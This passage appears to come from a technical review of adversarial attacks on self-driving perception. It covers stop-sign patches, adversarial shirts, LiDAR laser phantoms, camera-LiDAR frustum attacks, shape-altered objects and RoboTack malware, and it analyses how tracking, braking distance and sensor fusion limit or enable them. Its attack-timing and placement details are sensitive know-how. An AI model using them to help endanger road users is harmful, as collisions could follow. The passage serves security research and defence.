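A later summary of the work, *Poster* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), gives 90% instead of 100% for YOLO v2 with only the second correction. The original paper's average of 28% is consistent with 100%, and the two figures differ by a single run.

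The average component-level rate understates the change. For RP2 on YOLO v2, it rose from 71% to 88%, but at the distances the researchers considered critical for this detector (5 to 20 m), it rose from 33% to 85%. At 25 mph, the share of runs with a violation rose from 0% to 100%.

Combining the corrections had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects because the tracker needs several detections in a row. Suppose it creates a track after four consecutive detections, as Apollo's does, and the detector finds the sign with probability p in each of n frames. The run of four can begin in the first frame or directly after a miss, so for n between 4 and 8 its probability is:

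p⁴ × (1 + (n − 4)(1 − p))

Over seven frames, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 87% reduces the chance of a track from 100% to 80%. Lowering the detection rate to 53% reduces that chance to 19%. An attack can therefore lower the detection rate considerably before the car's behaviour changes much, but lowering it further then has a large effect.

The next table applies this formula to the combined redesign, using only the last few metres before the car must brake at 6 m/s².

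| Detector and speed | Stretch before braking | Frames | Sign detected | Calculated chance of no track | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 8 | 12% | over 99% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 8 | 65% | 57% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 15–20 m | 7 | 6% | over 99% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 8 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 15–20 m | 7 | 53% | 81% | 80% |
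| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 20–25 m | 6 | 7% | over 99% | 100% |

A few metres of road therefore account for nearly the whole result. The formula is less accurate for the original attacks, partly because it ignores tracks that the software creates further away. For three of the six combinations, it predicts a late track in 20–34% of runs, but none of those runs ended in a violation.

Low speed protected the car best. At 25 mph, the car can wait until about 10 m from the line to brake, and the newer detectors recognise the sign more reliably at that distance. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 worked in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m and caused no violations. Wang and colleagues then added a smoothness constraint to the pattern, which raised the success rate at that distance to 42% but lowered it from 93% to 24% between 20 and 25 m. The car crossed the line in one of ten runs, which is too few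 to distinguish from no effect. Wang and colleagues leave the problem of making the attack work at close range to future work.

### When unmodified attacks did affect the driving

The paper's abstract states that the earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects", but its later experiments qualify this. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates, which they describe as a vehicle's safe and maximum deceleration. The table gives each tracker's hit count (H) and reserved age (R).

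| Tracker (H, R) | Braking | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (4, 6) | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
| Apollo (4, 6) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (3, 5) | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (3, 5) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| Research tracker (4, 40) | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |
| Research tracker (4, 40) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The unmodified attack caused violations in 11 of 30 runs with gentle braking (37%) and none of 30 with hard braking, an average of about 18%. The differences between trackers are too small to interpret with ten runs each.

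Under the redesigned attack, the car ran the stop sign every time, even though the research tracker keeps a lost object for 40 frames. The attack starts hiding the sign at the distance where the detector would normally first detect it, so the tracker never creates a track to keep.

However, the results for gentle braking are hard to reconcile with the braking distance. From 35 mph, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m to stop. YOLO v5 almost never found the attacked sign beyond 30 m, so the car should have crossed the line in every run, but it stopped in time in 19 of 30. Either the simulated car could brake harder than it was set to, or the distances in the recordings do not exactly match the distance from the stop line.

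The test also has no clean sign for comparison. YOLO v5 detected a clean sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m, and in none beyond 40 m, so a car that needed 36 m to stop would often have run a clean sign too. The 18% is therefore good evidence that the first result depends on how hard the car can brake, but a poor estimate of how often the attack alone would cause a violation.

Pedestrians are a second exception. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector, and a version of it redesigned in the same way as the stop-sign attacks. They added the patterns digitally to real video and then ran the same kind of simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first for the original attack and then for the redesigned one.

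| Speed | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The original shirt pattern caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. An attack can therefore carry through to the driving even if nobody designed it around the braking distance. The original shirt happened to work better than the stop-sign attacks at the distances that matter for braking. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 missed the wearer in 37% of frames but missed the sign attacked with FTE in only 12%.

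The published results include no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the 47% has no baseline. Much of that average comes from YOLO v2, which had a collision in every run at 30 and 35 mph, the speeds at which it also seems to have failed on a clean stop sign. With YOLO v3 and v5 alone, the averages are 33% for the original shirt and 82% for the redesigned one. The shirt patterns were digital and lacked the folds, shadows and printing errors of a real shirt, so these collision rates are less realistic than those for the printed signs.

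### What the simulation leaves out

Real detection errors cluster, which makes long gaps more likely than random deletion does. But clustering can help the car when the tracker has no track yet. In the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 at 30 mph, for example, the detector found the sign in 53% of frames just before the braking point. With independent frames, the chance of four detections in a row was 19%. If the light or angle on a given day instead made the detector either find the sign throughout that stretch or miss it throughout, the tracker would get its track in 53% of approaches, and the expected violation rate would fall from 81% to 47%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the comparison shows that the reported 80% depends partly on how the simulation draws its errors.

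Ten runs per combination also leave wide margins of error. No violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and ten violations in ten with a rate as low as 74%. The main contrast between the original and redesigned attacks is large enough to hold despite these margins, but differences between neighbouring cells often aren't. More runs would not remove the uncertainty that comes from reusing detection rates from one set of recordings. Four hundred frames from a single sunny road are much less informative than 400 frames from different places and days.

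One of the five failures is weak evidence about driving, because the attack hardly worked on the detector. SIB fooled Faster R-CNN only beyond 40 m. Wang and colleagues suggest that their pre-trained version of the detector differed from the one the attack's developers used, which would make the test closer to a black-box attack than to the white-box attack in the original paper. The redesigned attacks were made with full knowledge of the detector, which favours the attacker. All four detectors were also several years old, or nearly so, when the paper appeared.

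The simulated car had one planner and relied entirely on its camera to find the sign. Shen and colleagues describe detailed maps as a foundation of almost every module in driverless vehicles that operate in a limited area. If the map contains the sign, the planner may have that information before the camera detects anything. A map doesn't help with pedestrians, and Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the camera with LiDAR instead. Either check could make the violation and collision rates much lower than those in the simulation. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear. The pilot study described plans for tests on a vehicle-sized research chassis, but the 2023 paper reports only simulated driving.

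### Later tests by other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with the same signs, detectors and driving software. Wang and colleagues' project page still listed the code as "coming soon" in January 2026. Later authors have nevertheless relied on the first result. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), for example, cites as a central reason for testing on hardware in a closed loop the finding that attacks with success rates above 70% still failed.

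The closest thing to a replication is in *AdROD*, where Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used SysAdv to test a defence. They attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and approached it with a vehicle-mounted camera. Their undefended YOLO detector showed almost the reverse of the pattern Wang and colleagues measured.

| Distance to the sign | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | attack ineffective |
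| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

The researchers explain that the camera could not capture the pattern in enough detail beyond 12 m. Given where these errors occurred, a car at 25 mph would have had several metres to detect the sign before its braking point at 10.4 m. The same attack can therefore succeed or fail on the road depending on the camera, the detector and the print quality, even if its patch was designed for the critical distances.

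Wu, Guo and colleagues also tested the patch in a closed loop, using the OpenCDA driving system and the CARLA simulator. The detector processed the simulated camera images, so the researchers did not need to assume that errors were independent. The software began to stop the car after three detections within a short time, two of them consecutive. With a clean sign, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h (12 to 25 mph). With the attacked sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed over half, even after the researchers weakened the patch somewhat by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. When they matched the brightness fully, the car still missed more than 10%.

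This supports the finding that a redesigned attack can make a simulated car run a stop sign, and that this is easier at higher speeds. But the simulated patch was probably stronger than the printed one. If the detector had recognised the sign reliably beyond 12 m, as it did on the private road, the car would normally have made its three detections in time.

When Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the detector on fewer images per second, as an overloaded computer might, the undefended car's failures still depended mainly on its speed. Frame rate mattered less than might be expected because a detector that misses the sign throughout the critical stretch does so however many images it processes.

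A CARLA study with a simpler driving system seems at first to contradict the idea that the original attacks are harmless. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) changed the texture of a simulated stop sign. They modelled the patterns on earlier attacks that had not been designed around the braking distance. The car drove at 85 km/h (53 mph) and braked at a constant rate once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. It stopped about 4 m before the clean sign and 10 m beyond the attacked one.

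The attack delayed braking by 14.6 m, or about 0.6 seconds at 85 km/h. This short delay mattered because braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 46 m, three times as far as from 30 mph, so the car had no extra distance in which to stop. Romano Martinez and colleagues don't describe a tracker, and they report only one stopping position per condition, so their result doesn't show how often the attack would work.

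Their first defence changed how the car braked and left the detector as it was. The software estimated the distance to the sign from the height of its bounding box, calculated the deceleration needed to stop in time and braked accordingly. The car then stopped about 7 m before the attacked sign. A controller that brakes harder when the sign is detected late can thus compensate for a detection error, as long as the car is still farther from the sign than its minimum braking distance.

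Distance also limits attacks with the opposite aim, which make a car stop for a false stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured how often a car on the PASS platform stopped for an object that its software wrongly recognised as a stop sign. The paper's new attack worked from as far as 30 m, while SIB worked only from about 15 m. The minimum braking distance at 30 mph is 15 m, so a car that first recognises the false sign at that distance has just enough room to stop.

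An attacker can also make a car brake too late by slowing its software, even when the car detects the stop sign correctly. *SlowPerception* tested such an attack in a stop-sign scenario at 25 to 35 mph and in a lane-change scenario. The attack caused the intended violation or collision in an average of 97% of runs across the two scenarios, while two earlier attacks of the same kind never did. On filmed scenes, it delayed the tracker's output by an average of 2.5 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 34 m in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

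Wu, Guo and colleagues used a closed-loop test to evaluate a defence called AdROD. It randomly generates slightly different versions of the detector while the car is driving, so that a patch designed for one version is less likely to fool the others. One mode runs ten versions on every frame. It reduced the average miss rate on the private road to 2.5%, but processed only 5.4 frames per second on a computer suited to vehicles. The other mode saves computing power by starting the extra detectors only after a tracked object has suddenly disappeared for three frames. Its miss rate averaged 5.8%, and it processed an average of 13.9 frames per second under attack.

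In the simulator, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the continuous mode still missed none, but the economical mode occasionally did, because the tracker has to detect the sign before it can register that the sign has vanished. At high speed, the car sometimes passed the attacked sign without the tracker ever starting a track for it. On the private road, the two modes' average miss rates differed by only about three percentage points, which did not reveal this failure in the economical mode.

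## What a second sensor changes

The simulated cars in the stop-sign tests relied only on a camera to detect the sign. Many automated vehicles also carry a LiDAR, which could detect a pedestrian whose patterned shirt hides them from the camera. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that stickers and paint change an object's texture but not its shape, so they barely affect LiDAR data. For the same reason, a LiDAR is little help in checking whether the camera has read a sign correctly.

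Even when the LiDAR detects the pedestrian, the planner may not receive that detection. That depends on how the software combines the two sensors.

### How the software combines two sensors

In early fusion, where a neural network merges the sensors' data before detection, training determines how much each sensor counts. As a simplified example, suppose the network takes a weighted average of the two sensors' scores, each from 0 to 1, and reports an object if the average is above 0.5. With equal weights, a pedestrian who scores 0.9 from the camera and 0.8 from the LiDAR averages 0.85. If an adversarial shirt lowers the camera score to 0.1, the average falls to 0.45 and the network misses the pedestrian, even though the LiDAR score hasn't changed. If the LiDAR has 70% of the weight, the average is 0.59 and the network still reports the pedestrian. Real networks don't use fixed weights like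 these, so engineers have to test how a network responds when the sensors disagree.

Late fusion often uses hand-written rules to match the two detectors' lists of objects and determine which sensor takes priority. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues, Apollo and Autoware.AI both work this way. The design is modular and easier to debug than a fusion network, and engineers can build safety rules into it.

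The next table compares four possible rules, using invented error rates and assuming that all errors are independent. An attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 90% of frames, and the LiDAR misses the same pedestrian in 5% of frames without any attack. In a separate attack, laser pulses create a phantom in the LiDAR data in 75% of frames, and the camera happens to report an object there in 1%.

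| Rule | If the camera misses the pedestrian and the LiDAR reports them | Frames with the pedestrian missing | Frames with the phantom present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Pedestrian kept | 4.5% | 75% |
| Both sensors must agree | Pedestrian dropped | 90.5% | 0.75% |
| LiDAR prevails | Pedestrian kept | 5% | 75% |
| Camera prevails | Pedestrian dropped | 90% | 1% |

None of these rules protects against both attacks. A third sensor allows a majority vote. If that sensor is a radar that misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames and reports a false object in 1%, the voted output would omit the pedestrian in 13% of frames and include the phantom in 1.5%.

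Some systems merge the sensors in the tracker, where detections from both update the same track. If the camera loses a car, a LiDAR detection still resets the count of missed frames. If the camera misplaces the car, a Kalman filter weighs the two positions by their expected noise. For camera position z₁ with variance σ₁² and LiDAR position z₂ with variance σ₂², the combined position is:

z = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

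Suppose an attack shifts the camera's estimate of an object's position by 2 m. If the noise standard deviation is set to 1 m for the camera and 0.2 m for the LiDAR, the combined estimate moves only 8 cm. With equal noise settings, it moves 1 m. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore treat camera-only perception as a condition for patch-based tracker hijacking to carry through.

However, the software must first match the two detections to the same car. If the camera's box is too far from the LiDAR's, the software may treat them as two objects. Under the either-sensor rule, the planner would receive both the real car and the phantom. The LiDAR would prevent a collision with the real car, but the phantom could still cause an unnecessary stop.

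### A phantom made of laser pulses

An attacker can create false LiDAR points with a laser that imitates the returning pulses. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues first reproduced an existing version of this attack and tried it on Apollo's LiDAR detector. None of their patterns made the detector report an obstacle. A likely reason is that the false points covered only 8° horizontally, less than a vehicle close ahead would cover.

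They then used optimization to find arrangements of points that the detector would misclassify as an obstacle. They measured what their laser could do to a real LiDAR and added the resulting points digitally to 300 frames from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California. With 60 points, the most their equipment could place reliably, they created an obstacle 2–8 m ahead in about 75% of cases. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) identifies the attacked detector as the one in Apollo 2.5.

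A real vehicle can return about a thousand points, far more than the attack needed. Apollo's software flattened the point cloud into a top-down grid and lost some height information, so it grouped reflections from the road with the false points. One phantom that began with 20 false points contained 283 points in the detector's output. Cao, Zhou and colleagues suggest removing ground reflections before detection.

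The phantom could also last long enough for a tracker to start tracking it. When a pattern worked in one frame, it also worked, on average, in more than 75% of the next 15 frames (about 1.5 seconds). If the pattern had an independent 75% chance of working in each frame, it would have about an 89% chance of producing four consecutive detections within those 15 frames.

To test the effect on driving, Cao, Zhou and colleagues fed Apollo 3.0 a sequence of frames in which the attack had succeeded. The planner cut the vehicle's speed from 43 km/h to zero within one second, a deceleration of about 12 m/s². This is twice the harder braking rate in the stop-sign simulations. The simulator had no physics engine, so the vehicle did exactly what the planner commanded. At the stop-sign simulations' harder rate of 6 m/s², a real car would need 2 seconds and 12 m to stop, so it would reach the phantom while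 still braking.

In a second scenario, the vehicle waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. The missing physics matters less here because the vehicle was already stationary. The phantom was also less than 15 m away, the distance Apollo needs by default to steer around an obstacle.

Both scenarios are good evidence of how the planner responds to a phantom, but not of how often a roadside laser would create one. Cao, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that aiming at a LiDAR on a moving car is difficult and that they had not shown it could be done. They also attacked LiDAR perception alone, with no camera data to check the phantom against. They recommend sensor fusion as a defence but warn that it needs most of the sensors to be working correctly.

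### Placing the phantom in line with a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) bypassed that defence without attacking the camera. Their "frustum attack" adds a few tens of false LiDAR points in line with a real object, inside its frustum, which is the widening volume of space that the object's box in the camera image covers.

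The attack exploits the fact that a single image doesn't directly measure distance. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears at horizontal image position:

u = fX / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. A point 1 m to the left at a distance of 20 m therefore appears in the same place as one 0.5 m to the left at 10 m. If a real car is 20 m ahead and the LiDAR reports a phantom at 10 m in the same direction, the camera's box around the real car can match the phantom, so even a rule that requires both sensors to agree may accept it.

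Software could partly check an object's estimated distance against its apparent size. A 1.8 m wide car at 20 m looks as wide as a 0.9 m object at 10 m, so if the car were wrongly placed at 10 m, its calculated width would be too small. But vehicles differ in size, and the check would have to tolerate ordinary errors in the bounding boxes.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models. The fusion models combined the sensors at three levels: the camera's interpretation of the scene, the features inside a network, and the tracker. The attack compromised models at every level, including the tracker, and required no knowledge of the perception software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the placement of the points, which makes the LiDAR dominate the fused result.

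A phantom between the vehicle and the car ahead could cause hard braking, but one beyond the car ahead may not affect driving at all, because the vehicle already has to keep its distance from the real car.

### An object that neither sensor reports

Fusion relies on at least one sensor being right. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption by changing an object's shape, which affects both the laser returns and the camera image. They started with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, then used an optimization to move points on the surface by up to 2 cm along each axis until neither detector reported the object.

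They placed the objects digitally in 100 recorded road scenes, 7 m ahead of the vehicle. They tested two LiDAR and two camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, using only scenes in which the software always detected the unaltered object. An attack counted as a success only if both the LiDAR and the camera detector missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered it. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench and 91–97% for the toy car. Random dents of a similar average size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary damage does not explain the result.

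Cao, Wang and colleagues chose 7 m as the braking distance from 25 mph. That distance assumes a deceleration of 8.9 m/s², while a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 10.4 m. The difference matters little for this attack because the cone also evaded both detectors at more than 95% of the positions tested between 5 and 35 m.

The physical tests produced similar results.

| Test | Normal object detected | Altered object detected |
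|---|---|---|
| Full-size 75 cm cube, LiDAR on a vehicle | 84 of 99 frames | 1 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone, camera and LiDAR | 19 of 20 positions | 2 of 20 positions |
| Same cone, with a LiDAR detector not used in its design | 16 of 20 positions | 3 of 20 positions |

The researchers lost access to the vehicle during the project, so they never tested a full-size object with both sensors. For the small-scale test, they printed the cone at 1:6.67, set it on a paper road and scaled up the LiDAR measurements.

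Apollo 5.0 then drove a simulated vehicle in LGSVL on a single-lane road at 30 km/h. The vehicle hit the cone in all 100 runs with the altered cone and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal one. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had no detections from which to create a track, whatever its settings.

This is stronger evidence than a replay of successful frames, because Apollo processed new camera and LiDAR data as the vehicle moved. But all 100 runs used the same cone on the same road, with only small differences in the vehicle's path. They show that this cone worked reliably in this scene, but they don't establish a 100% collision rate for such objects in general.

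The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detectors, but objects designed for one combination of detectors worked against another about 75% of the time on average. This suggests an attacker with less knowledge could still often succeed. Among the defences, smoothing the sensor data reduced the success rate to 66%, and retraining the camera detector on altered objects reduced it to 69%. Cao, Wang and colleagues propose adding radar or sensors at other positions on the vehicle, but they didn't test either.

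### Choosing when to disturb the camera

An attacker can also leave the LiDAR alone and disturb the camera when even a short error is dangerous. Jha's *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an attack from 2020, called RoboTack. RoboTack is malware that alters the camera's pixels or the detector's output, so the attacker must already have access to the vehicle's software. That is a much stronger assumption than being able to place a sticker.

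RoboTack exploits the tolerance for detection errors that fusion and tracking need in ordinary driving. Jha reports that detectors can misplace an object by up to 10 m without an attack. 99% of continuous runs of misses lasted no more than 31 frames for pedestrians and about 59 for vehicles, or about 1.6 and 3 seconds at 20 frames per second. An attack that stays within these limits can look like an ordinary failure.

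The malware chooses a false movement to suit the nearest relevant object. As in tracker hijacking, a car staying in the vehicle's lane appears to move out (or disappears), and a car staying in another lane appears to move in. To choose the moment, it calculates a safety margin:

δ = d(safe) − d(stop)

RoboTack looks for the shortest disturbance that would make the vehicle's safety margin dangerously small. The margin is the distance the vehicle can travel before reaching another object, minus its minimum braking distance. A small neural network takes the current margin, the object's speed and acceleration, and the length of the disturbance, and predicts the margin afterwards.

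Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph, where the minimum braking distance is 15 m, and a stationary car is 25 m ahead. The margin is 10 m. If the car vanishes from the software's output for one second and the vehicle doesn't brake, the vehicle covers 13.4 m. The margin is then −3.4 m, so full braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the stationary car is 55 m ahead instead, the margin is still 26.6 m when the car reappears.

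This is why a randomly timed disturbance is much less effective than RoboTack's, which starts when the margin is below 13.4 m. If the margin is that small for only 3 seconds of a one-minute drive, a disturbance at a random time has a 5% chance of starting in that period.

Jha demonstrated the RoboTack attack on Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, making the software wrongly conclude that an object was leaving the lane. According to Jha, the attack overcomes both tracking and fusion by disturbing the Kalman filter. The more weight the filter gives to LiDAR, the less a camera error can move its estimate, so the attack would have less effect on a system that relies mainly on LiDAR for position.

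Another study in Jha's presentation compared chosen errors with random ones, although it covered hardware and software faults rather than attacks. A statistical model of Apollo identified 561 faults that would lead to collisions, and the researchers reproduced 460 of them (82%) in simulation. Random sampling found none. The faults included false throttle and steering commands as well as missing objects, so these figures don't measure RoboTack's advantage, but they are consistent with Sadeghi and colleagues' finding that random tests can miss dangerous errors.

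### LiDARs that resist false pulses

The 2019 laser attack relied on the LiDAR firing its pulses in a consistent sequence, which let the attacker predict when to send false returns. The timing has to be precise. The LiDAR calculates distance as half the pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues proposed randomizing the timing or shape of the LiDAR's pulses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list similar protections in next-generation LiDARs. Random timing makes it hard to place false points at a chosen distance, and a pulse "fingerprint" lets the receiver reject returns that don't match what it sent. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that creating a phantom within 5 m remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. The 2019 result is therefore a weaker guide to current vehicles, since its phantoms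 were 2–8 m ahead.

The protections aren't complete. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also cite attacks on next-generation LiDARs and electromagnetic interference that can alter the point cloud or switch a LiDAR off. Checking where a pulse came from wouldn't stop the altered cone or the cardboard that made a parked car appear about to pull out, because the reflections from both are genuine.

### Attacks on newer fusion networks

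Cao, Wang and colleagues tested only rule-based fusion. Many newer networks instead convert camera and LiDAR features into a shared top-down grid, called a bird's-eye view, and detect objects on that grid. This works only if the features from both sensors line up.

Using recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR input to BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and LiDAR data, by one second. The network misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle 10 m ahead. Errors of this size are unsurprising, because when a car is travelling at 30 mph, a one-second delay puts a stationary object's LiDAR features 13.4 m from where they should be.

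An attacker who delays a sensor doesn't need to create a particular false box, and earlier attacks have caused delays of more than 8 seconds. But this attack was a proof of concept on recorded data, and BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to LiDAR delay. Software that discards old data would prevent the mismatch between sensors, though the vehicle would then have to drive with one sensor fewer.

In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) tested several bird's-eye-view models, including DAL, which combines camera and LiDAR. They collected data in the CARLA simulator across seven route and weather combinations, with more than a hundred vehicles and pedestrians. For DAL, they drew on the altered-object method of Cao, Wang and colleagues. They concluded that even the fusion models had limited resilience and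 that attacks often transferred between models.

This extends the earlier finding to networks that merge the sensors before producing a list of objects. However, the report's main measure is mean average precision, a detection score over many objects. Like other perception scores, it doesn't show whether the errors affect the driving. In the planning experiment's example scene, the software fails to detect a car and a collision follows, but one scene isn't enough to estimate a collision rate.

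### What single-sensor results leave uncertain

Few studies have tested attacks against sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that researchers had evaluated only four of them (7%) with fusion.

The published success rates for the other 55 could be too high. In the example with four fusion rules, the attack hid the pedestrian from the camera in 90% of frames, but under the either-sensor rule the pedestrian was missing from the fused list in only 4.5%. That figure assumes that the LiDAR's misses are independent of the camera's, but heavy rain can affect both sensors at once. If the LiDAR missed the pedestrian in 30% of frames in that rain, the pedestrian would be missing from the fused list in 27%.

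The rates could also be too low, because fusion creates errors that a single-sensor test cannot reveal. A delayed LiDAR might still detect every object when tested alone, but cause a fusion network to miss a car because the camera and LiDAR inputs no longer match. A small shift in the camera's bounding box may seem harmless in a camera-only test, but it could stop the fusion software from matching that box to the LiDAR's.

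Cao, Wang and colleagues, and Hallyburton and colleagues, designed their attacks specifically to defeat fusion, so their high success rates are weak evidence of how untested attacks, such as an ordinary camera patch, would perform against it. To find out, researchers would need to run the same patch in the same closed-loop scenes with the LiDAR on and off.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite benchmark results in which fusion improves robustness against single-sensor attacks. This is plausible because an attacker who can only put stickers on a car has no obvious way to hide the car from LiDAR, so a rule that keeps every LiDAR detection should prevent many collisions. The same rule would do nothing against the altered cone, and it would make the vehicle more likely to brake for a phantom obstacle created by a laser. The protection fusion provides therefore depends on the rule and on what the attacker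 can change.

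## Lane keeping, car following and end-to-end driving models

Trackers and fusion rules work on lists of objects, so they can ignore an object that appears in only a few frames or keep one that briefly vanishes. Some driving functions don't depend on such a list. A lane-keeping network outputs the lane's shape, a car-following network outputs the distance to the car ahead, and an end-to-end driving model outputs a planned path or a steering command. The controller uses these outputs in every frame, without requiring them to be consistent across several frames.

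Some errors still don't affect the driving. The controller, the vehicle's inertia and any hand-written rules after the network can reduce or override them.

### How a wrong number becomes a wrong movement

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide, with 0.95 m to spare on each side. An attack shifts the network's estimate of the lane's centre 1.2 m to the left. If the error persists, the controller steers the car to the false centre, and its left side ends up 25 cm over the line.

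If the error occurs in every other frame, a controller that steers in proportion to the reported offset roughly averages the correct and false positions, so the car settles about 0.6 m from the true centre and stays in its lane. If the error occurs in five of every six frames, the car settles 1 m from the centre and just crosses the line. The same pattern of errors would never delete a track in Apollo, which needs six consecutive misses, but in lane keeping every wrong frame has some effect.

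The car also needs time to move sideways. If the network reports a bend with a radius of 180 m on a straight road, a car that follows the false bend at 30 mph accelerates sideways at about 1 m/s² (v²/r). It moves ½at² in time t, so it reaches the line after 1.4 seconds, or 28 frames at 20 frames per second. If the false bend has a radius of 60 m, the car takes 0.8 seconds, or 16 frames. Even with the tighter bend, a single wrong frame moves the car less than 4 mm and gives it a sideways speed of about 15 cm/s, which the next correct frames can cancel. The car's inertia protects it against brief errors, much as a tracker's memory does.

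In car following, an error in the distance estimate also causes a proportional error in the real gap. Suppose the controller keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds, which is 20 m at 30 mph. If the network reports twice the true distance, the car closes up until the real gap is 10 m. This does not cause a collision while traffic flows steadily. But if the car ahead brakes and both cars brake equally hard, the following car has to start braking within 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5 to avoid hitting it.

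Many driving systems use a PID controller to turn the network's output into commands. If e is the difference between the desired and actual value, such as the angle to the planned path, the command is:

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d(de/dt)

A PID controller's three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and an engineer chooses their weights K. The accumulated term hardly reacts to a brief error, but the rate-of-change term reacts strongly to a sudden one. Whether the controller weakens an attack therefore depends on its settings and on how the false output varies over time.

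An attacker can cause such errors from outside the car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that used road markings to cause harmful driving, including the attack on automated lane centring in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

Other attackers edit the camera image directly. In *Adversarial Driving* (2023), Wu, Yunas and colleagues did this in a closed loop to push a simulated car out of its lane. According to *AD²*, perturbations designed with full knowledge of the network worked better than random noise. But the car used a simple single-camera model and drove without traffic, and the measure of success was the change in steering angle.

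### Where route rules overruled the network

Wong and colleagues tested complete driving programs, called agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They ran three agents in a closed loop and left the agents' code unchanged for the main tests.

- Rails outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly.
- NEAT outputs waypoints, a series of points for the car to drive through, and PID controllers turn these into commands.
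- TCP outputs both waypoints and commands.

NEAT and TCP also receive the GPS coordinates of points along the route. If the waypoints lead too far from the next route point, a rule ignores their direction and steers the car towards that point.

The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the rules or the controller settings, and could only place a fixed patch in the scene. The researchers designed patches to stop the car or steer it off course.

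The patch for an agent that uses waypoints was optimised to minimise Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²), where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. If this sum is zero, every waypoint lies at the car's current position, so the plan is to stay there. The patches stopped all three agents on a straight road, so none finished the route. TCP stopped in all three trials. It did not stop for a patch of random noise, or for one designed without correcting for the simulator's lighting.

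Bright simulated daylight bleached the patch's colours, so Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on the patch. This also makes the result less realistic, because a printed patch would have to work in changing sun and shadow.

The steering patches failed at first. They were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on a straight road, and to keep it going straight at a right turn. They changed the direction of the waypoints, but the steering commands stayed close to normal. To find out why, the researchers switched off the route rules and, in separate runs, replaced the network's output with a constant false direction.

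| Error in the planned direction | Route rules on | Route rules off |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, TCP | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| Patch, NEAT at the right turn | Car makes the turn | Car still steers right |
| Constant false direction, TCP or NEAT | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |

The TCP result is unusually clear evidence of where an error stops propagating, because the agent, road and patch were the same in both conditions and only the rule determined whether the car left its lane. The rule also blocked a constant false direction, so a stronger patch would not have helped the attack at that location.

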